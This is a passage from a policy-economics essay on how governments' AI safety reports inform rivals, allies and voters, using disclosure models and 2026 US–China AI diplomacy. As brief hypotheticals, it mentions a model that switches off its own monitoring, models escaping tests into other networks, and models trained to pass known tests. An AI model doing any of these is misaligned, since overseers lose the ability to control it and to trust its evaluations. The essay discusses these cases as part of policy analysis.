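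A report is more informative when slanting it is harder or riskier. If c doubles to 2 while σx² stays at 2, the report removes 77 per cent of the uncertainty instead of 59. Outsiders who can rerun a test or auditors who can read the raw logs would raise c. More accurate testing helps less when readers are unsure of the motive. Suppose errors in the laboratory's test add a variance of 0.25. Eliminating them raises the share of uncertainty removed from 80 per cent to 100 if readers know the motive, but only from 54 per cent to 59 if σx² is 2, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the motive.

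A government with a well-known motive might prefer to be unable to slant its reports, since readers correct for the slant on average and slanting still has drawbacks for the government. In Nguyen's derivation, a government that does not yet know how strong its motive will be expects to gain from being able to slant only if the variance of that strength, σx², exceeds the square of its average. If the average is 2, the government expects to lose when σx² is 2 and to gain when it is 10. So the governments whose motives are hardest to judge have the least reason to hand publication to an independent office.

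### Adding up the audiences

Fischer and Verrecchia's manager faces one audience. Their model can be applied to a state safety report by treating x as the sum of four weights, which represent how much the government currently wants voters, allies, industry and rivals to think its AI models are safe. A weight is negative if the government wants that audience to worry. Fischer and Verrecchia did not themselves make this claim about governments.

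If the weights vary independently, their variances add. The table uses an assumed variance of 2 for each audience's weight and keeps σθ² and c at 1.

| Weights that readers are unsure of | Variance of x | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| One | 2 | 59% |
| Two, independent | 4 | 50% |
| Three, independent | 6 | 45% |
| Four, independent | 8 | 42% |
| Two that always rise together | 8 | 42% |
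| Two that always cancel out | 0 | 100% |

When readers don't know how much weight a government gives to an audience's reaction, they learn less from its report. The first such audience reduces what they learn by more than the next three combined, so a rival that already finds a government hard to read loses relatively little information when the public starts paying attention.

The last row corresponds to discipline, but having two audiences pull in opposite directions is not enough to produce it. Suppose buyers always push the government towards "safe" and the legislature always pushes it towards "unsafe", by the same amount on average. The average slant is then zero, but if the strength of each push varies independently, the variance is 4 and the report removes only half the uncertainty. The report regains the lost information only if the two pushes grow and shrink together. A budget crisis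 could cause this by making the government want both export revenue and safety funding more. If the weights offset each other only partly, with a correlation of −0.5, the variance is 2 and the pair does as much harm as one audience alone.

The calculation assumes that all four audiences draw the same estimate from the report, that the government's benefit rises in proportion to that estimate, and that everyone knows what the government loses by slanting it. These are strong assumptions. A voter who sees a headline and a foreign engineer who studies the appendix, for example, will not usually reach the same estimate. The calculation also assumes that the government's wish to look safe is unrelated to how safe its AI models are. A government with a dangerous model may well have more to hide. If so, it will make bad results look more like good ones, and the report will reveal even less.

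Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, give some support for treating the motive as a mixture. They observe that governments may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at once, under pressure from legislatures and their own bureaucracies. But they doubt that such aims can be reduced to a single number, which is how a model with one x represents them.

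*Deceiving Two Masters* (Feller and Schäfer, 2019) is a closer match than the original model. In it, investors read a manager's report to value the company, and future employers read it to judge the manager's talent. Neither group knows how much the manager cares about its opinion or the other's. When employers start using the report, the manager has a new reason to exaggerate, and investors cannot tell how much exaggeration this adds. Each group's use of the report therefore makes it less informative for the other. Feller and Schäfer state that their main results hold with more than two groups.

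They also find that investors can sometimes learn more from a report that omits information about talent, even though talent affects the company's value. This happens when investors are very unsure how much the manager cares about reputation and when talent accounts for little of their overall uncertainty. By analogy, a government might make its technical findings more believable to a rival by leaving out a national ranking that mainly interests voters.

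### When more readers raise the stakes

In these models, readers are unsure how much the government values each audience, and they may also be unsure how willing its officials are to bend a result. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show. Observers want to know the first but see only the combined result. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about skill at gaming and less about the quality observers care about. Adding observers can raise the stakes and so leave the existing ones with worse information.

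This can happen even when everybody knows how much the new audience matters to the government. Suppose the only uncertainty is about officials' willingness to bend results, and a second audience doubles the reward for bending them. A given difference in willingness then changes the slant by twice as much, so the slant's variance quadruples before readers adjust. With the earlier numbers, the share of uncertainty the report removes falls from 59 per cent to 42, the same fall as in the table for two weights that always rise together.

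A reader can improve a report by committing to react to it less. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same two economists give an example in which a reader who always makes the best use of the data it receives ends up responding with a strength of 0.7. The reader would do better to commit to 0.6, because people would then manipulate the data less. The better data would justify a response of 0.75, but the reader has to keep to 0.6 or the manipulation will return.

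A rival government would struggle to keep such a promise, because its analysts have every reason to make full use of a good report. Keeping it would also do little to prevent distortion if the reporting government was slanting the text mainly for voters, who have made no such promise.

Higher stakes can also make information better. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, used either to hold schools accountable or to decide admission to leading universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when admission depended on the result, which is consistent with richer students preparing for the test. Yet the scores also became better predictors of how students later did at university. One possible reason is that students try harder when a test matters. Similarly, a testing office that knows foreign experts will read its work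 may test more carefully, and the extra care could outweigh the added slant.

### Why silence has two explanations

So far, the government could misstate its result but would face some penalty. If readers can check every published result, the government can only publish the true result or withhold it. The unraveling argument assumes that every sender wants every reader to think well of it.

Two accounting models from 1990 dropped that assumption. In *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, Darrough and Stoughton (1990) studied a firm that reports to the financial market while another firm decides whether to enter its industry. Good news raises the firm's value to investors but may also attract the newcomer. The other model is Wagenhofer's, which Suijs (1999) restates and extends in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*. In it, an opponent takes a harmful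 action if it believes the firm's value exceeds some threshold, and the firm can hide its value but cannot lie about it.

This invented example applies Wagenhofer's model to AI. A government tests a domestic AI model that is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 for reliability. Domestic readers value the government's programme at the published score or, if the government publishes none, at the average score of governments that don't publish theirs. A rival that believes the score is 70 or more speeds up its own programme, which lowers the government's payoff by 50.

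| True score | Government's payoff if it publishes | Payoff if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 | 40 | Silence |
| 40 to 70 | 40 to 70 | 40 | Publish |
| 70 to 90 | 20 to 40 | 40 | Silence |
| 90 to 100 | 40 to 50 | 40 | Publish |

Governments with weak results stay silent to avoid embarrassment at home, while those with scores between 70 and 90 do so to avoid provoking the rival. The average score among silent governments is exactly 40, so readers' beliefs are correct on average and the rival does not react. But a third of silent governments have strong models, so the rival cannot treat silence as proof of weakness, and governments with strong models no longer have to publish to avoid suspicion.

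A withheld safety test is ambiguous in the same way. Officials may have found a fault that would embarrass them before voters, or a capability that would alarm or help a rival. The ambiguity depends on these two motives for withholding applying to different results. If the fault that would embarrass the government is also the one an attacker could exploit, officials have both reasons to withhold the same bad result, and readers can still take silence as a bad sign.

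Unraveling can still occur when a reader is hostile. Wagenhofer's model always has an equilibrium in which everyone publishes, because readers assume the worst about anyone who does not. Partial silence can occur only for some combinations of the threshold and the harm, which Suijs notes are uncommon. The numbers in the table allow both outcomes.

Suijs then assumed that publishing reduces the publisher's payoff by a fixed amount. For a government, this could reflect the work of declassifying a report and removing details that would help an attacker. Any such reduction, however small, rules out everybody publishing, and it can also lead to nobody publishing. Suppose publishing takes 10 points off a government's payoff, and the rival reacts at a score of 55, which takes off another 40. If nobody publishes, readers assume an average score of 50, and no government can do better by revealing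 its own.

With other numbers, governments publish their worst results and hide middling ones. Suppose publishing still lowers a government's payoff by 10, but the rival reacts at a score of 50 and its reaction lowers the payoff by 70. Governments with scores from 50 to 70 stay silent, so the rival takes silence as a sign of strength and reacts. A government with a weak model publishes its poor score to prevent that reaction. The score is true, but the rival would be wrong to take its publication as a sign of general candour.

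It also matters when a government decides to publish. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that competing firms would sometimes commit to sharing information before they learn what it is, but that their incentives diverge once they know. Silence is therefore easier to interpret under a rule made before testing begins, such as a duty to publish every completed evaluation, than when officials decide after seeing the results. Penalties for concealment also make silence less likely to mean a bad result. Marinovic and Varas model managers who risk litigation if they withhold bad news, and cite Toyota's $1.2 billion penalty over its handling of unintended acceleration. Few officials who withhold a safety test face a comparable penalty.

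### Distortion without a false sentence

Readers may get the wrong impression from a report even if they can check every figure in it. A government can slant a report through its choice of test and comparison, the headline, vague wording and the timing of publication.

A laboratory that runs many tests can publish only the most flattering result. If ten equally good tests measure the same quality with random errors, the best result exceeds the truth on average by about 1.5 times the typical error. A rival that knows the laboratory chose the best of ten can subtract that excess. If the rival knows only that the number of tests was between 2 and 20, the right correction could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.9 times the typical error.

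An agreed standard test would narrow the choice, but partial improvements can make the problem worse. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers find that when evaluations determine prices, making a heavily gamed measure somewhat harder to game can increase gaming, because trust in the measure rises faster than opportunities to game it fall.

A ministry has even more freedom in choosing what to compare a result with. The hypothetical model switches off its monitoring in 4 of 100 trials. If the previous version did so in 8 and a foreign competitor's model does so in 2, the ministry can truthfully write that the fault has halved or that it is twice as common as in the foreign model. It would choose the first comparison to attract customers and the second to get money for safety research.

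Voters and busy legislators may read only a report's headline, such as "the model passed most tests", while a rival's specialists read the appendix. A slanted headline therefore probably misleads a capable rival least, unless the rival's leaders rely on press summaries instead of their own specialists.

Vague wording can describe very different results. "Rare" could mean 4 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and a reader cannot prove the author wrong in either case. Technical complexity can also hide a result, but it is not a reliable sign that the author has something to hide. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models managers who can use complexity either to give investors more precise information or to confuse them. These managers issue complex disclosures after both very good and very bad news, and the market may react more favourably to complex releases than to simple ones.

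A ministry can also hold back a bad result until a trade deal is signed, or release a good one just before a budget vote. *Not Only What But also When* analyses a manager who may receive two pieces of news over two periods and chooses when to reveal them. If investors knew what the manager knew, the final share price would not depend on when the news arrived or when the manager disclosed it. Timing affects their judgement because they cannot tell how long the manager has had the information. Giving test dates in a safety report removes part of this uncertainty, though readers still cannot see results the laboratory has not published.

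The government risks little by using any of the five methods, because nobody can catch it in a lie. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, this corresponds to a low c. When σx² is 2, a report removes 59 per cent of the uncertainty if c is 1, but 42 per cent if c is 0.5. A report full of checkable figures can therefore be a poor guide to how safe a model is overall, even if every figure turns out to be accurate.

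### Learning the slant from earlier reports

An obvious objection is that governments publish more than once. If an institute regularly makes domestic AI models look safer than they turn out to be, a rival can measure the average error and subtract it from the next report. In the simplest version of the model, comparing one report with the truth reveals the slant completely.

A rival cannot learn a government's slant from its reports alone. A run of favourable reports could come from a government with safe models or from one that badly wants to look safe, and more reports of the same kind would not show which. The rival needs an independent measure of the truth, such as its own test, a leaked result or a later accident. It also needs the slant to stay fairly stable. Suppose the rival's uncertainty about the slant has a variance of 2, and each comparison with the truth has an error variance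 of 2. The remaining variance is 1 after one comparison and 0.4 after four, but only if the slant was the same each time. An election, a new minister or a change in who approves the text can make the earlier comparisons misleading. The White House's June 2026 instruction is already one such change for the American reports.

A rival can also study the motive directly. *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Zheng and Zou, 2017) tested this part of Fischer and Verrecchia's model on American companies. Rules introduced in 2006 required companies to disclose more about executives' pay, which told investors more about what managers stood to gain from a higher share price. Companies adopted the rules at different times, so Zheng and Zou could compare those that had adopted them with those that had not. Investors responded more strongly to earnings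 reports from companies under the new rules, mainly when those companies were profitable. This supports the prediction that readers rely more on a report when they understand its author's motives, although a stronger response does not by itself prove that investors judged the companies more accurately.

Governments make no equivalent disclosure of their priorities, and budget requests or legislators' letters seldom show how much each audience influenced a particular decision.

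A rival may misjudge some reports if it corrects them for the bias it finds in the reports it can check most easily. Chinese researchers can rerun many American tests of Chinese open-weight models and measure how far the published results differ from their own, but they cannot rerun American tests of unreleased American models. Officials who want foreign buyers to choose American products have reason to be harsh about the Chinese models and generous about the American ones. A correction based on the reports about Chinese models could therefore shift estimates of the American models in the wrong direction.

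## The case for telling rivals, allies and the public separately

If a report confuses readers because officials wrote it for rivals, allies and the public at once, the government could address each separately. In the fullest version of this proposal, allies receive complete test results, including prompts, logs and error rates. Rivals receive incident notices over a private channel when a failure might affect them. The public receives a summary without the details that would help an attacker.

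The case is partly practical, because allies and rivals need different information. An ally that runs the hypothetical model that switches off its own monitoring needs the prompts that trigger the fault, which no sensible ministry would publish. A rival needs to hear quickly if such a model has escaped into the rival's networks. A Chinese expert whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping American–Chinese framework unrealistic and recommends narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents.

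The proposal also depends on the claim that a rival will trust a message written for it alone more than one written for everybody. Theory supports this claim in some cases and contradicts it in others.

### When private messages work and public ones fail

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, which allows only two possible truths, if each of two audiences would believe the government in private, both would also believe it in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third possible truth and finds cases of "mutual subversion", where the government can credibly tell each audience something in private but nothing in public.

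Suppose a laboratory can find that a model is sound, has a fixable fault, or is dangerous. Each reader chooses among three responses, one suited to each finding. The table shows what the government gains when a reader's response fits the truth. Its gain from any other response is zero. The numbers are invented, but their signs follow McLean's example.

| Finding | Gain from the rival | Gain from the ally | Gain from both in public |
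|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Fixable fault | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Dangerous | −3 | +1 | −2 |

A rival might exploit a dangerous model, while an ally might stop paying for a joint safety programme if it learned that a model was safe.

In private, the government can honestly tell the rival whether the model is sound. Suppose a rival that hears "not sound" prepares for a fixable fault, which it thinks is likelier than real danger. The government then gains 1 by telling the truth if the model is sound or has a fixable fault. If the model is dangerous, the government also says "not sound" but gets 0, because the rival prepares for the wrong thing. The government would not do better by lying in any of these cases. It can also honestly tell the ally whether the model is dangerous, provided an ally that hears "not dangerous" plans for a fixable fault.

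A public announcement conveys no information. A government would not announce "sound", because it would gain 1 from the rival but lose 3 with the ally, and the same net loss of 2 deters it from announcing "dangerous". Announcing only whether the fault is fixable does not help, because if a rival that hears "not fixable" prepares for danger, a government with a dangerous model will claim that the fault is fixable.

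McLean also proves that such cases cannot arise if the government could privately tell each audience the whole truth, or reveal the same single finding to both. Separate messages have this advantage only when each audience receives a different part of the truth. In the example, the rival learns when a model is sound but never learns that one is dangerous, although an incident line is meant for reporting danger.

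McLean points out that the choice between public and private disclosure can itself reveal information. If a government publishes its good results and asks for a private meeting about the others, the rival can infer from the request alone that some results were not good.

### Secrets that a rival could expose

Research on crisis diplomacy also supports speaking privately. Many scholars had argued that leaders must make threats publicly, because a leader who then backs down is punished at home, a penalty known as an audience cost. Kurizaki (2007) points out in *Efficient Secrecy* that a public threat also makes it harder for the other leader to give way, since that leader faces a domestic public too. A private threat puts less pressure on its sender to carry it out, but it can be just as effective because the other side can comply without humiliation.

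Suppose a government discovers that a rival's AI model is disrupting its hospitals, and privately tells the rival to shut the model down or face sanctions. The rival's leaders can comply without seeming to take orders from abroad, so by Kurizaki's argument they might act on the warning if they believe it. If they doubt that their model is responsible, they will still want evidence.

*Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) considers secret promises that leaders make to reassure an adversary. The adversary could publish such a promise, which might anger the leader's public or allies. The adversary has some reason to believe the promise because the leader took that risk.

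For safety reports, this argument applies better to private admissions than to private assurances. If a government privately tells a rival that a model escaped from a test, while its public summary calls the tests secure, the rival could do serious political damage by releasing the message, which makes the admission more credible. If the government privately says that the model is safe, exposure would do it no harm, so the rival learns no more than it would from a press release. The risk of exposure also discourages governments from admitting problems. And exposure is less of a threat to officials who can plausibly deny what they said, so a written notice through an official channel is more convincing than a remark over dinner.

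### Public reports and the average reader

*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) replaces the two or three possible truths with a continuous scale, so a message can be more or less exact. Let θ be the danger a model poses, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two readers each choose a level of precaution. The government wants both levels to equal θ, and its loss from each reader is the square of the gap between that reader's level and θ. Each reader wants a level of θ + b, where b is that reader's bias. Bias here means the difference between what the reader and the government want, not the reporting bias discussed in earlier sections.

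If the government reports to each reader privately, a reader with no bias can learn the exact level of danger, θ. A reader with a small bias can learn only which of several ranges θ falls into, and one with a bias of 0.25 or more in either direction learns nothing. If the government reports publicly, it behaves as if it were talking to one reader whose bias is the average of the two readers' biases.

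Suppose an ally has a bias of +0.5, because it would restrict the model much more than the government thinks necessary. A rival has a bias of −0.4, because it would take too few precautions with its own similar models. In private, the government would play down the danger to the ally and exaggerate it to the rival, so neither would believe it. But their biases average only 0.05. A public report can use N grades if the average bias is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). That limit is about 0.083 for three grades and 0.042 for four, so the government could use three grades in a public report.

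Each grade is 0.2 narrower than the one below it, which is four times the average bias. "Low" covers values of θ from 0 to 0.53, "medium" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" covers the rest. The three grades remove about 81 per cent of each reader's uncertainty, measured by variance.

To see why the government uses the grades honestly, suppose θ is 0.8. If the government says "medium", both readers estimate the danger at 0.7, so the ally takes precautions of 1.2 and the rival 0.3. Saying "high" would raise their estimate to 0.93. This would move the rival closer to what the government wants but the ally further away, and the government's total loss would rise from 0.41 to 0.47.

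This outcome depends on the two biases nearly cancelling out. If the rival came to share the government's view, its bias would fall to 0, the average would rise to 0.25, and a public report would convey nothing. Private messages would then be better, because the government could tell the rival the exact truth. Public reporting also fails if the government gives three-quarters of the weight to the ally's response, since the weighted average becomes 0.275.

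Goltsman and Pavlov find that senders generally do better with private messages when the average bias is large, and with public messages when it is small and the readers want very different things. McLean's mutual subversion cannot arise in this model, because two biases below 0.25 cannot have an average above 0.25. It can occur in other models where readers can verify senders' statements.

The same mathematics applies to a message sent to one reader whose bias is equally likely to take either of two values. A private message to a divided government may therefore work much like a public one. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes such a division in the American cabinet, where the commerce secretary favours selling chips to China and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish. A Chinese official who sends a warning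 to Washington cannot be sure whose view will determine the response.

### Combining a public grade with private detail

A government can also publish something and tell each audience more in private. In Goltsman and Pavlov's model, the best mix of public and private messages is sometimes better for the sender than either channel alone. It is never worse, because the sender can leave one channel empty.

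In one of their examples, an ally has no bias and a rival has a bias of +0.25, meaning it overreacts to danger. The government publishes "high" if θ is at least 0.73 and "low" otherwise. It then privately tells the ally the exact value of θ, but only if it published "high". The table compares this with the best each channel can achieve alone.

| Arrangement | Ally's uncertainty removed | Rival's uncertainty removed | Government's average loss |
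|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | 100% | 0% | 0.146 |
| Public message only | 56% | 56% | 0.135 |
| Public grade, with detail for the ally after "high" | 61% | 59% | 0.129 |

The rival believes a published "low" because the government withholds its full results from its ally, even though the ally wants exactly what the government wants. The rival overreacts, so the government is tempted to publish "low" when the danger is slightly above 0.73. But a false "low" would also lead the ally to take too few precautions, which the government wants to avoid. If the ally always received the full results, a false "low" would not mislead it, and the rival would have no reason to believe the published report.

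The proposal to routinely send allies complete results would therefore remove them from the audience for the public report, and the report would lose any discipline they imposed on it. In a related example from McLean, a politician has to tell the truth to both foreign investors and the European Union before voters can believe what he says. But withholding results from an ally would be difficult in practice. Once "low" is public, the government and the ally would both prefer to talk further, and Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that this makes their arrangement look unnatural.

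A private meeting can also inform people who do not attend. Goltsman and Pavlov imagine a company that meets its lender only when business is very good or very bad. Shareholders can see that they are meeting, but not what the company reveals. In the underlying example, both readers have a bias of +0.25, so neither purely public nor purely private messages would convey anything. Some information gets through if the government meets one reader privately when θ is below about 0.02 or above 0.93, and not otherwise. An incident line could have the same effect if outsiders can tell when governments are using it.

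A neutral go-between can help too. With a reader whose bias is +0.25, the best rule is to have the go-between send "high" every time θ is above 0.83 and one time in ten when it is not. These false alarms make "high" less alarming, so the government is more willing to report real danger. The rule removes a quarter of the reader's uncertainty, while direct private talk removes none. Goltsman and Pavlov find that when two readers have moderate biases in the same direction, a separate go-between for each works best. This result favours separate channels, but both governments would have to trust the go-between and the reader would have to tolerate deliberate false alarms.

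### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

The United States and China had tried a closed dialogue on AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety (White House, 2024). Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, although the White House listed China's science and industry ministries among the participants. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, those ministries had only a supporting role. Beijing seemed to see the dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

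That channel did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two presidents did agree later in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that negotiating that simple statement took more than a year, and that the talks risked opening a gap between China and Russia. Even in private, Beijing had to consider how Russia, an important partner, would react.

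The governments tried again in September 2026, during President Xi's visit to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the leaders met. Afterward, the White House said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue by November, open a communication channel for incidents, and use President Trump's new term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House's account appeared in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which opens with the words "Delivering for Americans".

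China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave reporters a different version. According to *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he said the leaders had agreed to make good use of "AI dialogue mechanisms" and prevent the misuse of AI. The report mentions neither "super intelligence" nor an incident channel. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the agreement on a channel to both governments, so Wang's omission was probably a matter of emphasis.

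The two governments' accounts differed more after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The United States had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

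Bessent gave more detail in a television interview with CNBC, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's general words about human control are compatible with Bessent's account, but they commit China to much less. A third country comparing the two could be fairly confident that the leaders discussed human control, but less confident that China had accepted a limit on autonomous weapons.

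Trump also described the same policy differently to different audiences. In Shenzhen he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. In Washington, after midterm elections in which many voters had opposed unrestricted data-centre growth, he announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. Wang had told American visitors in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

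Chinese officials attended the Shenzhen talks, so they already know what the leaders said there. They can compare American statements with what they heard to learn which parts of the conversation the White House is willing to defend at home. A private assurance that no American official repeats in public may have little support in Washington.

By early December, no one appears to have reported that the incident channel had been used or that the dialogue had met. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, since governments could use a closed channel without telling anyone.

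### Leaks and missing information

Either party to a closed negotiation can make it public. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives an example from military talks. After Xi's September visit, Beijing revealed that the two countries were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents. The *South China Morning Post* later reported that progress was slow because American officials disagreed. This publicity probably did neither side much harm, but a notice about a dangerous AI model could become public in the same way.

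Allies can also pass on what they receive. If five allies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking a document, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. With 20 allies, it is 88 per cent.

In the earlier example of Farrell and Gibbons's model, the government gained 4 by telling an ally about an unsafe AI model, but lost 5 if the rival and the voters found out. If a private message has a probability p of leaking to both, the government expects to gain 4 − 5p by being honest. The ally can therefore believe the message unless a leak is more than 80 per cent likely. Under this condition, the government can credibly share results with five allies but not with 20.

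A leak can even make a message to a rival more credible. In the same example, the government loses 3 by admitting to the rival that a model is unsafe. If there is at least a 75 per cent chance that the ally, but not the voters, will hear that admission, the expected gain from warning the ally makes up for the loss.

Separate versions cause the most trouble when readers can compare them. McLean describes a candidate who promises higher pensions at a care home and then praises a smaller state on television. A resident who hears both can draw conclusions from the difference. A public safety summary can leave out the prompts in the full report without contradicting it. But if the summary claims "no serious faults" while a private notice reports an escaped model, a reader who sees both will have reason to doubt the government's other reports.

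Political disputes can also cut off communication between rivals. Chinese and American officers hold regular talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air, under an agreement signed in 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these talks stopped in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. They have since proved more resilient, with a round going ahead in Shanghai in November 2026, days after the US restricted remote access to advanced chips.

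Even over a secure line, a government can share only what it knows, and US officials may learn of a failure inside an American AI company only if the company chooses to tell them. Suppose a country finds foreign AI agents in its networks, and an accident and an attack are equally likely. The other government sends a notice after 90 per cent of the accidents it knows about and none after an attack. If companies report every accident to their government, the absence of a notice means a 91 per cent chance of an attack. If they report only half, 55 out of 100 accidents produce no notice and the chance falls to 65 per cent, so a country that treated silence as proof of hostility would be wrong more than a third of the time.

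Delay also makes a claim of accidental escape less convincing. Once the other country has found the agents, an attacker would lose nothing by making the same claim. An earlier notice is more convincing because an attacker would have to give up surprise to send it. The government can send such a notice only if the company reports the escape before the other country discovers the agents.

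## The case that rivals learn more from their own tests than from reports

A country that finds foreign AI agents in its networks does not have to rely on the other government's explanation, because its engineers can copy the agents' code, trace what they took and judge whether the intrusion looks like an accident. A sceptic can extend this reasoning to everything a government publishes about AI safety, and argue that competent rivals give it little weight and rely on what they can test, observe or steal. Voters, allies and customers may shape a report's wording, but on this view the wording has little effect on what rivals conclude.

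### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about how a state will behave. Snyder's summary in *Robert Jervis* defines a signal as a statement of intentions that is easy to make, and an index as evidence that is either too hard to fake or inherent to the state. A minister's speech about peaceful aims is a signal, and the range of the country's missiles is an index. Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, but the match is not exact because an index need not be a message. For example, a rival that tests a model itself can learn the model's failure rate without anyone intending to disclose it.

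A single safety report can contain both.

| Content of the report | Signal or index? | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is under control" | Signal | Nothing |
| Failure rate of an open-weight model, with test scripts | Index | The rate, by rerunning the test |
| Failure rate of an unreleased model | Signal | Nothing until a release or a leak |
| A flaw that an AI model found in public software | Index that the flaw exists, signal that the model found it unaided | The software |
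| A three-month delay to a release, for safety reasons | Index of the delay, signal about the reason | The release date |
| A promise to test all future models | Signal, unless breaking it would do the government real harm | Later conduct, in part |

Governments and companies can also manipulate indices, a problem Jervis studied too. A company could train a model to pass a well-known test, or release a harmless open-weight model and keep a more dangerous one for its own use. In the second case, a rival would accurately measure the released model but learn little about the one the company kept.

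Readers may also disagree about what counts as an index. In a second article from 2013, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo gives the example of unrest inside an adversary's country. Someone who believes that leaders start wars to distract their publics will treat the unrest as a warning, while someone who doubts this will ignore it. Similarly, a delayed release is evidence of caution only to a reader who thinks safety problems, rather than chip shortages, usually cause such delays.

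### What a rival can test

A rival can test an open-weight model almost without limit. The rival can run thousands of trials, remove the safeguards, retrain the model and examine its internal calculations. American and British testers had this access to the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Chinese government cannot test Anthropic's models in the same way, because the company keeps their weights secret.

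A rival can usually send questions to a commercial model and read the answers, but only through the company's filters. Suppose a rival asks for dangerous help 100 times and gets it twice. Without a filter, the model might give that help 40 times in 100, and the filter blocks 95 per cent of those answers. Or it might give it only 4 times in 100, and the filter blocks half. The test results are the same in both cases, but the first model is far more dangerous if somebody removes the filter.

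Anthropic's models show how much this access can vary. The company released Fable 5 publicly in June 2026. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes it as a version of the more restricted Mythos model, with guardrails to prevent its use for cybersecurity. A rival that got past the guardrails could learn something about Mythos itself, but how much was disputed. The White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious bypass. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole.

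Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China, but some people there still use them. *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese reactions by the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Chinese programmers are fans of the company's coding tool. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic added restrictions to Fable 5 to keep Chinese AI laboratories out, then softened them after Western researchers objected.

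A government can shut off this kind of testing quickly. On 12 June, export controls that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Two weeks later, the government partly reversed the order and let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (ChinaTechNews, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory that had planned to check American claims about these models would have abruptly lost access.

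A rival has no legitimate way to test an internal or military system, though it can ask for access. Keegan, in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*, relays a *New York Times* report that an employee of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic's representatives at a conference in Singapore, apparently to make such a request. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that Anthropic refused and that the request was not officially from the Chinese government. The request still alarmed White House officials.

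The other option is theft. One unnamed source told Semafor that the June export controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has confirmed this, and the evidence behind the suspicion is unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the group did gain access, it could compare American statements about Mythos with the model's behaviour, and readers in Washington could not be sure which statements it had checked.

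### Where a report adds most

The sceptical view is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weakest for secret ones. The difference can be roughly estimated with the reporting-bias model from the earlier sections, in which a report removes 77, 59 or 42 per cent of readers' uncertainty, depending on how risky misreporting is for the government. Suppose misreporting is riskiest when outsiders can rerun the test and safest when they cannot. Suppose also that the rival's uncertainty before any test or report has a variance of 1. Finally, assume the rival's own test is very accurate for an open-weight model, with an error variance of 0.05, and much less accurate for a commercial one, with an error variance of 1.

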